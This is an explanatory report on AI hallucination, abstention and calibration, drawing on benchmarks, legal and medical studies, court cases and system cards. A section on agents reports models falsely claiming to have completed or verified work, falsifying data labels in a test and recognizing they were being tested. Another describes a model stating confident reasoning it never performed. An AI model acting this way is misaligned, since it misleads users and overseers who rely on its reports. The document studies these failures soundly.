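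The newest models in PhantomBench date from 2025. Later evidence suggests that the leading models have improved, at least when the missing information ought to be in a document. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani tested models in 2026 with 204 questions about long documents, each asking for a figure that the document did not contain. GPT-5.5 responded correctly 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 96.6% of the time, and Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, made no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, so the improvement had not reached every leading model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, covers false premises and missing inputs as well as ordinary factual errors, and describes the model's results as the best of any Claude model up to then on nearly every measure of honesty.

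Web search also helps with invented concepts. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstained after searching for one, probably because the search found nothing. A search is less likely to make a model abstain on a rare subject, because it may return a few loosely relevant pages. Some hospitals and government agencies also can't let a model search the web at all.

### Does reasoning make models worse at abstaining?

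Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this training made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average, and that abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training concentrates on. A likely reason is that nearly all the training problems have an answer, so the model has little chance to learn that some don't.

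The models may detect the difficulty without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. Nguyen and colleagues found similar evidence in small open models. If models already have this information, further training could teach them to use it.

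Later results are more mixed. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with it. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% with high reasoning effort. But the rate was higher at medium effort (33.5%) than at low effort (28.8%), and Opus 4.5 stayed at around 45% at every setting. More reasoning also tended to produce longer answers with more claims, and so more opportunities for error.

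In PhantomBench, the reasoning models generally hallucinated more than the others, but they came from different developers, so reasoning may not be the cause. Comparing two settings of the same model is better, and gpt-oss-20b did better with medium reasoning than with low (see the table above). But at the higher settings the model often reached its output limit before it gave an answer, and Jung and Gonen counted only the answers it finished, which weakens this comparison too.

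The effect of reasoning evidently depends on what else the developer trains the model to do. GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, guesses far less on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The 24% figure is for models from before mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A model asked to prove that it always gives a prime could list 40 correct examples. But when n is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Any proof of the claim must therefore contain a false step, however convincing it looks. The examples show only that the formula gives a prime in the first 40 cases.

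A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, would reject a false proof. Such checking is one reason AI has progressed so rapidly in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has already helped solve long-open problems. When a program can check the result, a model can make many failed attempts without anyone relying on them.

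A right final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a checked proof. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A test that grades only final answers can't detect the bad method in the first calculation. Astra's 98% shows that it can find the answers to extremely hard problems, but not how often its explanations contain mistakes. Those mistakes matter to someone who wants to learn the method or apply it to another case.

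Hallucination rates often exclude such mistakes as well. Fan and colleagues, for example, define hallucination to exclude faulty reasoning, which they treat as a separate kind of failure. A model could have a low hallucination rate and still draw bad conclusions from accurate facts.

In most subjects outside mathematics, no program can confirm that a conclusion follows from the evidence. A simple case is two sources that contradict each other. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions with accompanying text. In ten of them, two sources gave conflicting answers and the right response was to abstain, but GPT-4o-mini chose one of the two answers every time.

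Hintsanen then added a filter that asked each question three times, reworded it and asked again, and compared the answer with the accompanying text. It blocked answers that were inconsistent or had little in common with the text. GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations fell from 19 to 10 across the 50 questions. The conflicting sources accounted for 10 of the original 19 errors and 7 of the remaining 10. The model had settled on one source and consistently repeated its answer, which passed the filter because it also appeared in the text.

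Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better on these questions. GPT-4o-mini then made no errors on the conflicting sources, although it also abstained on one of the ten questions it could have answered. So a model that can recognize a conflict between two sources may still ignore it unless instructed to be cautious. But the experiment included only ten conflicting questions, and its models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) were already old in 2026, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is today.

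The evidence on false or unsolvable problems in mathematics is also older than the best results. AbstentionBench and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* both date from 2025, when models were much weaker at mathematics. Greater ability should help a model notice that a claim is false, because it can look for a counterexample such as n = 40. But the model must then also abstain, and solvable problems test neither step, so we can't tell from a high score on them whether Astra has the weakness Kirichenko and colleagues found.

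A model that solves hard problems may still fail easy ones. In November 2026, Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a test of 544 elementary prompts, some with images. One requires the model to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test is meant to measure whether a model gets such tasks and slight variations on them right every time, since a model that usually succeeds will still fail some users. Google says leading models have improved significantly on the test over the past six months. It is also running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

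### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When it finishes, it usually writes a short report for the user. Even if every statement in the report about the outside world is true, the agent may claim to have done something it never did. That claim can be checked only against the record of what the agent did.

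The GPT-6 Astra system card describes two tests of whether models report their own work honestly. In one, OpenAI gave models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and checked their final messages for false claims that they had completed an action, had access to a tool, had verified their work, or were still working in the background. In the other, models got tasks that would normally require a web search, but the search tool did not work. A model failed if its final message did not say that search was not working. Otherwise, a user would probably assume that an answer from the model's memory was based on current sources.

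Sol failed four times as often as Astra on the coding test and ten times as often with the broken search tool, but these ratios don't show how common misreporting is. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke misreporting, so it does not expect the rates on them to match those in real use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage misreporting, so the products may do better.

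OpenAI also tested the models on ordinary work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, had Sol and Astra each redo the final step with simulated tools, and used a language model to label any misbehaviour. Sol received a minor flag on 19.5% of the tasks and Astra on 13.6%. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples of minor misbehaviour, and says that flags for deception and for concealing uncertainty both became less common. Minor flags also cover other faults, such as using a password without permission, so if the labels are right, Astra gave misleading reports on fewer than 13.6% of the tasks. The reduction of about 30% on these everyday tasks is much smaller than the fourfold and tenfold improvements on the special tests.

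Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, found a far larger difference. In a simulated research project, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or failed to correct it. Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate as strong evidence of honesty, partly because Astra often recognized that it was being tested. At maximum effort, Astra wrote this in its reasoning in about half of Apollo's samples.

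GPT-6 Astra misreports its work less often than Sol did, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the test. The improvement has not continued on every measure. The newer GPT-6.2 models leave out known obstacles more often than Astra did.

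## How often do errors occur in legal, medical and news work?

Controlled studies measure an error rate by putting a known number of questions to a system and counting the wrong answers. Collections of incidents record only the errors that somebody noticed. They can show what kinds of errors reach a judge and what the consequences are, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many documents the same tools produced without a mistake.

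### Legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, the companies that run the main American legal databases began selling chatbots that retrieve cases and statutes before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval had brought hallucinations in one of its products "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products in *Hallucination-Free?* and compared them with GPT-4 without retrieval.

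The researchers used 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law.

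The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, is a hallucination even though the answer is right. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal.

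The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar overall hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or misleading nearly half the time. With only 202 questions, the overall rates are uncertain by about five or six percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool.

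Part of that difference comes from length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, the share of its answers with an error would have risen from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's share was 44%, so it probably also made more errors per word.

Many of the errors are hard to spot without reading the cited case. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not thereby got back any part of the loan money. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite holding. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. When a user asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+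 AI described a real case that another judge had decided.

Some of Westlaw's answers stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after it writes the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a step meant to prevent bad citations also removes the clue a lawyer would need to notice the error.

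The vendors can object that they promised something narrower. LexisNexis said in 2024 that it did not promise perfection, only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. The answer about Judge Wilgarten meets that standard because its link leads to a real case. The standard is reasonable for a search engine, but it doesn't help a lawyer who wants to rely on the answer itself.

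Thomson Reuters has a better defence of Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers. The product searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often has no relevant case or statute to cite. The tools hallucinated often on ordinary bar exam questions and did best on questions with a false premise, so the vendors can't blame trick questions for the hallucinations.

The age of the results is a more serious limitation. Magesh and colleagues published the final version in a law journal in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still quoted the range of 17% to 33% in June 2026. But the tests date from March to May 2024, when Westlaw's tool apparently ran on GPT-4, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterwards. The range is therefore a poor guide to how these products perform now. Newer models still have the problem. About a third of the claims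 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 made on HalluHard's legal questions failed the test's source check, even with web search. Magesh and colleagues also did not have lawyers answer the same questions, so their study can't show whether the tools were worse than a junior associate with an ordinary database.

### Fabricated material in court filings

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about filings that relied on material an AI system had made up. On 10 October 2026 the list contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

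Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the total was 712 in late December 2025. By mid-May 2026 it was 1,455. Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day both before and after May, which is a fast but steady rate. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025.

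The count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or what share of the bad ones the courts caught. Suppose lawyers used AI for ten times as many filings this year as last year, and the share containing an invented case fell by half. The number of bad filings would still rise fivefold. The count would also rise if judges and opposing lawyers checked citations more often, even if the number of bad filings stayed the same.

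The list also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. In the American entries, Vaquill found 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. Some of the rest were warnings, and in a few decisions on the list, the court never confirmed that AI was used.

The list also cannot show which tools are safest. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may only reflect how many lawyers use it, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In an appeal the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, now a Westlaw product. Its original developer had advertised in 2023 that CoCounsel did not make up facts.

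The errors on the list differ from those in the Stanford study. Legal Reader describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. In the examples that Magesh and colleagues give, the commercial research tools mostly misdescribed real law. The list probably undercounts misdescribed cases, because anyone can discover an invented case by searching for it, but they have to read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed.

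### An appeal with invented witnesses

A New Mexico court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons over an unchecked document he had used ChatGPT to prepare for a murder appeal. His client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, was appealing against his conviction and life sentence. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, and expected what he later called "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

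The brief Aarons filed described testimony from two police officers and two other witnesses who did not exist. It also attributed false testimony about threats and the gunman's clothes to other people, and misrepresented two earlier decisions of the court hearing the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives these details from the court's order. Aarons admitted he had not checked the brief before signing it.

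Retrieval might not have prevented these errors, because ChatGPT already had a record of the trial. They were failures of faithfulness to that record, not gaps in its knowledge of the law. Confirming that every cited case existed would not have revealed the invented officers. Finding them required comparing the brief with the transcript.

In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000. It also referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before the court until the board finishes any proceedings. The court struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval, who now has to wait while a new lawyer starts over. Aarons told Reuters that it was an honest mistake and that he hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts.

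National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes another case, a trademark dispute in New York, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October 2026 she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against him. Fourteen in 60 is 23%, but that rate comes from a single brief that came to a court's attention, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for the average brief.

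### Current models on legal assignments

The best recent evidence on legal work comes from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for law firms. It tests whether an agent can produce a finished document, such as a report on which contracts would be affected if a company were sold. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement listed for that task.

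When Artificial Analysis launched Harvey LAB-AA in July 2026, it did not check separately for hallucinations. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 came first with a pass rate of 14.2%, and that 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. Harvey's research then found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the judges therefore compare each document with the sources for the task. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Minor hallucinations, which are real errors but probably wouldn't change the legal interpretation, don't affect the score.

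The table shows selected results from November 2026, all at the models' maximum effort.

| Model | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

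Over 120 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra made about seven material hallucinations and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made about 200. The difference between 0.03 and 0.06 per task is only three or four hallucinations, which is too small to justify ranking the OpenAI models by this column.

Hallucinations are no longer the main reason why OpenAI's models fail these tasks. Even if each of GPT-6.2 Astra's seven hallucinations had been in a different document, they would have affected about 6% of the tasks, and the model failed 85%. It failed mostly because it missed requirements. Some of those misses may be wrong statements about the law that the hallucination check didn't catch, but many are probably omissions. A law firm that adopted Astra because it rarely hallucinates would still have to check for omissions.

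Pass rates are low partly because a model must meet every requirement to pass a task. If a task has 40 requirements and a model has an independent 96% chance of meeting each one, it will pass only about 20% of the time. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, another version of the benchmark, shows a similar gap. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of requirements but passed only 27.1% of tasks.

Vals AI's version has no separate penalty for hallucinations, and Muse Wonder beats GPT-6.2 Astra on it by 23.8% to 16.3%. Artificial Analysis's version has such a penalty, and Astra leads on it by 15.0% to 10.0%. The two versions also use different judges and software, so the penalty may not fully explain the reversal, but Muse Wonder's 0.89 material hallucinations per task must have lowered its score considerably.

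Neither leaderboard includes a score for human lawyers, so we can't tell whether passing a fifth of the tasks is poor by professional standards. Experienced lawyers might also miss one requirement in 40.

### Medical answers compared with those of physicians

Unlike these legal tests, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, has a human baseline. It consists of conversations that physicians wrote while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health workers, and covers advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians worked on the scoring criteria for each conversation. For the baseline, OpenAI had physicians in the relevant specialties answer the same prompts, with no time limit and with access to the web.

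GPT-5.4, running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0 and the physicians scored 43.7, according to TokenFeed. The model's lead was largest in documentation and research (Onyeije, 2026, a slide deck for health workers). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with several newer models, so the result does not reflect the best that AI can do now.

OpenAI deliberately made the test hard. Difficult conversations were about 3.5 times as common in the test as among the more than 15,000 candidate conversations. In about a third of the conversations, the physicians were trying to make the model fail. Scores in ordinary practice should therefore be higher, which is why Onyeije warns against reading the test scores as real-world rates.

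This selection probably puts the model at a disadvantage in the comparison with physicians, because OpenAI judged difficulty by how its own recent models performed, and a question that is hard for GPT-5 may be routine for a cardiologist. Other features of the test may favour the model. Lists of criteria tend to reward thorough answers, and a physician writing to a colleague might leave out points they both take for granted. The test also leaves out work inside a hospital's record system, where a doctor would know more about the patient.

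The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could write more complete answers than specialists on this kind of prompt, but much weaker evidence about safety. A model can lose points for leaving out useful advice as well as for stating something false, so a score of 59 does not mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. Rare but dangerous errors also have little effect on an average. If a model recommended a fatal dose in one answer in 1,000, scored zero for that answer and averaged 59.0 on the rest, its overall score would fall by only 0.06 points.

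A hallucination rate does not count omissions. If an AI system writes up a consultation and leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in the note may be true, yet the next doctor could prescribe penicillin. If the system invents a family history of hay fever, the note contains a hallucination that will probably harm no one. A useful test of clinical notes would therefore count false statements and omissions separately and have clinicians rate the likely harm of each error.

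The results on HealthBench Professional are compatible with the poor results on HalluHard's medical questions. An answer that gives sound advice with a bad reference would fail HalluHard's source check but could still meet the physicians' criteria.

### AI assistants and the news

The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

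The 45% figure covers more than errors of fact, although it is often taken as an error rate. Its main components, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, were serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. These add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both. The 20% is the closest of these figures to a hallucination rate, although it includes outdated information as well as invented details.

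The EBU's figure is also about four times the rate of major errors that OpenAI had reported for gpt-5-thinking two months earlier. Typical ChatGPT prompts are probably easier than questions about current events, whose correct answers can change from one day to the next. The journalists may also have graded more strictly than OpenAI's judge model, and the EBU's figure is an average over four companies' products.

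Gemini did far worse than the other three assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. The others averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant answered the same number of questions. The EBU attributed Gemini's result mainly to poor sourcing. Sourcing depends partly on how a product finds and displays its links, so Google might have been able to fix much of the problem without a better model.

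The EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study but caution that the overall results of the two studies are not directly comparable. OpenAI and Google have released several new models since October 2025, so the figures don't measure how their assistants perform today.

The study also has no human baseline. The journalists graded the assistants' answers, but not a matching set of answers or summaries by other journalists, who also make mistakes and misattribute quotations. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because people who get their news from an assistant may not visit the site that published it. In 2025, 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants to get news, as did 15% of those under 25. Grading by people outside the news industry would be more convincing, although the broadcasters' stake doesn't make the journalists' judgments wrong.

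### When equal error rates mean unequal harm

Someone choosing a system needs to know its expected harm as well as its error rate. Expected harm is the frequency of each kind of error multiplied by the harm it does, summed over all kinds.

Suppose that two AI medical assistants each get 1% of answers wrong. An ordinary error, such as the wrong opening hours for a clinic, costs $20, and a serious one, such as a wrong dose, costs $50,000. One error in 1,000 is serious for the first assistant and one in 20 for the second. Over 10,000 answers, each assistant makes 100 errors, but the expected cost is about $7,000 for the first and $252,000 for the second, which is 36 times as much at the same error rate.

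In the Harvey results, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%, so a firm that looked only at this column would choose Muse Spark. If a typical task has 50 requirements, Muse Spark misses 2.0 of them and Astra misses 3.1. But Muse Spark makes 1.62 more material hallucinations per task than Astra, so it is the better choice only if a material hallucination does less than about 70% of the harm of a missed requirement. That seems unlikely, because a material hallucination is defined as one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance.

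An error's severity also depends on the document's purpose, so no benchmark can determine it in advance. A person's clothing is a trivial detail in most texts, but in the brief for Sandoval's appeal it was evidence about who fired the gun.

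## Can a model show which of its answers to trust?

Whether a model's answers can be used unchecked depends less on its average error rate than on how well some signal separates wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a company will use answers unchecked only if at most 1% of them are wrong. One model is wrong 5% of the time, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones, so the company would have to check them all. Another model is wrong 10% of the time but gives each answer a confidence score, and only 1% of its high-scoring answers are wrong. The company can use the high-scoring answers unchecked, even though this model makes twice as many mistakes overall.

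### Calibration and sorting

Perfect calibration requires a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right at every level of confidence c:

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c

To test this, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and calculates the share of right answers in each group. The table shows the results for three imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right.

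| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| A | 80% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| A | 50% | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| B | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| C | 99% | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| C | 95% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| C | 90% | 250 | 125 | 50% |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Model A's confidence varies between answers, so a user can check the least confident ones first, but Model B's confidence is always 80%, which doesn't help a user choose between its answers.

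Although Model C is overconfident by 16 percentage points on average, its stated confidence sorts its answers exactly as well as Model A's does. Anyone with the table can correct for the overconfidence by treating "99%" as 95%, "95%" as 80% and "90%" as 50%, but no such correction could help Model B.

Researchers often measure sorting with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Models A and C both score 0.79, and Model B scores 0.5.

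Good calibration, like a low average error rate, can hide poor performance on some kinds of questions. Of Model A's 500 answers at 95% confidence, 50 might be to hard questions. If the model got 68% of those and 98% of the others right, it would still be right on 95% of the 500.

### Answering only when confidence is high

A system can answer only when its confidence passes a set threshold. Researchers call this selective answering, and they call the share of questions answered the coverage. A program outside the model can apply the threshold, so the method doesn't rely on the model to respond to a penalty stated in its prompt.

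The error rate among the answers a model gives can be plotted against its coverage, the share of questions it answers. Suppose Model A answers only when it is at least 95% confident, and this gives it 50% coverage and a 5% error rate. If it also answers when it is at least 80% confident, its coverage rises to 75% and its error rate to 10%. At full coverage, its error rate is 20%. Model B has the same error rate at full coverage, but its curve is flat because it has no basis for choosing which answers to withhold, and withholding some at random would leave its error rate at 20%.

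Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A threshold accepts 600 of the 1,000 answers, and 1% of those are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Accepted | 594 | 6 | 600 | 1% |
| Withheld | 306 | 94 | 400 | 23.5% |

The threshold stops 94 of the 100 wrong answers, but it also withholds 306 right ones, about a third of all the right answers. Users must either do without the 400 withheld answers or have someone check them. At five minutes each, that would take about 33 hours, compared with 83 hours for checking all 1,000. Six wrong answers still get through, and nothing distinguishes them from the 594 right answers that the system also marked as safe.

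The 1% error rate among accepted answers also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose people start asking harder ones, and the model gets 40% of them wrong. If the threshold still accepts 66% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones, it will accept 396 right and 24 wrong answers out of 1,000. The error rate is then 5.7%, even though the signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

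Models that abstain on their own also make this trade. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answers fewer AA-Omniscience questions than Claude Fable 5.1 but is wrong far less often when it answers. These results give only one point on each model's curve, so they don't show which model better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Fable 5.1 might match Carbon if it withheld the answers it was least confident about. Finding out whether those answers are more often wrong would require testing it at several confidence thresholds.

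### Claude Opus 5's overconfident answers

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states, as a percentage or through its choice of words. This signal fails when the stated confidence doesn't match the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

Opus 5 gave final answers more confidently than its reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics. This was the clearest problem Anthropic found when it reviewed the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. For the review, Claude Opus 4.8 summarized about 1.5 million training episodes, various Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

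In one episode, Opus 5 answered a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it noted that B was the typical answer to puzzles like this and concluded, "Hmm, without clearer net, I'll go with B." It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent where the faces meet, though it had never done that analysis. Someone who read only the reply would see a reason for choosing B and no sign of doubt.

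More rarely, the final answer differed from the one the model had reached in its reasoning. When asked how likely a codebase was to compile, Opus 5 settled on 0.85 several times and then reported 0.82. The difference is small, but it shows that even a numerical confidence may not be the one the model reached.

Anthropic gives no rate for these cases, and training may encourage them more than ordinary use does. A grader that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize the model for guessing confidently, which fits OpenAI's argument that training and evaluation reward guessing. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found seriously misleading accounts of how the model reached an answer in less than 0.01% of responses. But people who tried the model before its release complained of overconfident claims, which it often retracted later.

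Opus 5 nevertheless did almost perfectly on Anthropic's overconfidence test. In that test, a colleague gives the model a faulty command for a software tool it has never seen and asks for something similar. The model should read the documentation before running anything. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 is careful with unfamiliar commands. That care evidently doesn't extend to puzzles, so a company that has tested a model's confidence on one kind of task can't assume it is reliable on another.

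Overconfidence is also hard to grade. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, reports that OpenAI found more overconfident answers from GPT-5.5 in tests on realistic conversations, and thought grader mistakes might explain the increase. A single wrong answer doesn't show overconfidence, because even a calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Testing whether its confidence is too high requires a group of answers already known to be right or wrong.

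Anthropic's later system cards describe a related weakness in biology. Anthropic lists "poor technical calibration" and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch among the shortcomings of Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had identified in Mythos 5.1. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls that model "poorly calibrated" about how novel an idea is and which technical details matter.

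"Calibrated" has a looser meaning there, since nobody compared stated percentages with outcomes. The biology exercises also show that a model with this weakness can be very useful. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Such users depend heavily on the model's judgement and would need their own expertise to notice when it is wrong.

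### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a program can use these probabilities as a confidence score without asking the model anything. However, the score applies to a particular wording rather than to the answer it expresses. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 15% of the time. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, although the model gives the same answer 95% of the time. Long answers make this worse, because multiplying the probabilities of hundreds of tokens gives a tiny number even when every claim is right.

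Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method in *Nature* in 2024. A program asks the same question several times and groups together answers that imply each other. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, H is 0.92. If all ten differ, H is 3.32. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea, asking twice and withholding the answer if the two replies disagreed.

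Repeating the question works well for a birthday the model never learned, because its guesses will probably differ. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If hundreds of websites have copied the same wrong date for a battle, a model may give that date in all ten answers. The semantic entropy of those answers is then 0, as it would be for a fact the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't help with such systematic errors.

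Semantic entropy can also flag correct answers as guesses, because an ambiguous question can produce several different answers that are each correct under some reading. The method also takes more computation, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one.

### Signals inside the model

Some methods examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Researchers typically train a small classifier, called a probe, on examples where they know whether the model was right or whether the question had an answer.

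Nguyen and colleagues examined their ten open models just before the first token of each answer, when a model has a score for every token that could come next. They compared the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", with the highest score among all other tokens. In 97.6% of cases, this comparison correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

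The gap between the two scores also separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for a small Llama model on reading comprehension to 0.91 for a Qwen model on questions that combined several facts. At the average, a randomly chosen unanswerable question would look more answerable than a randomly chosen answerable one about 19% of the time.

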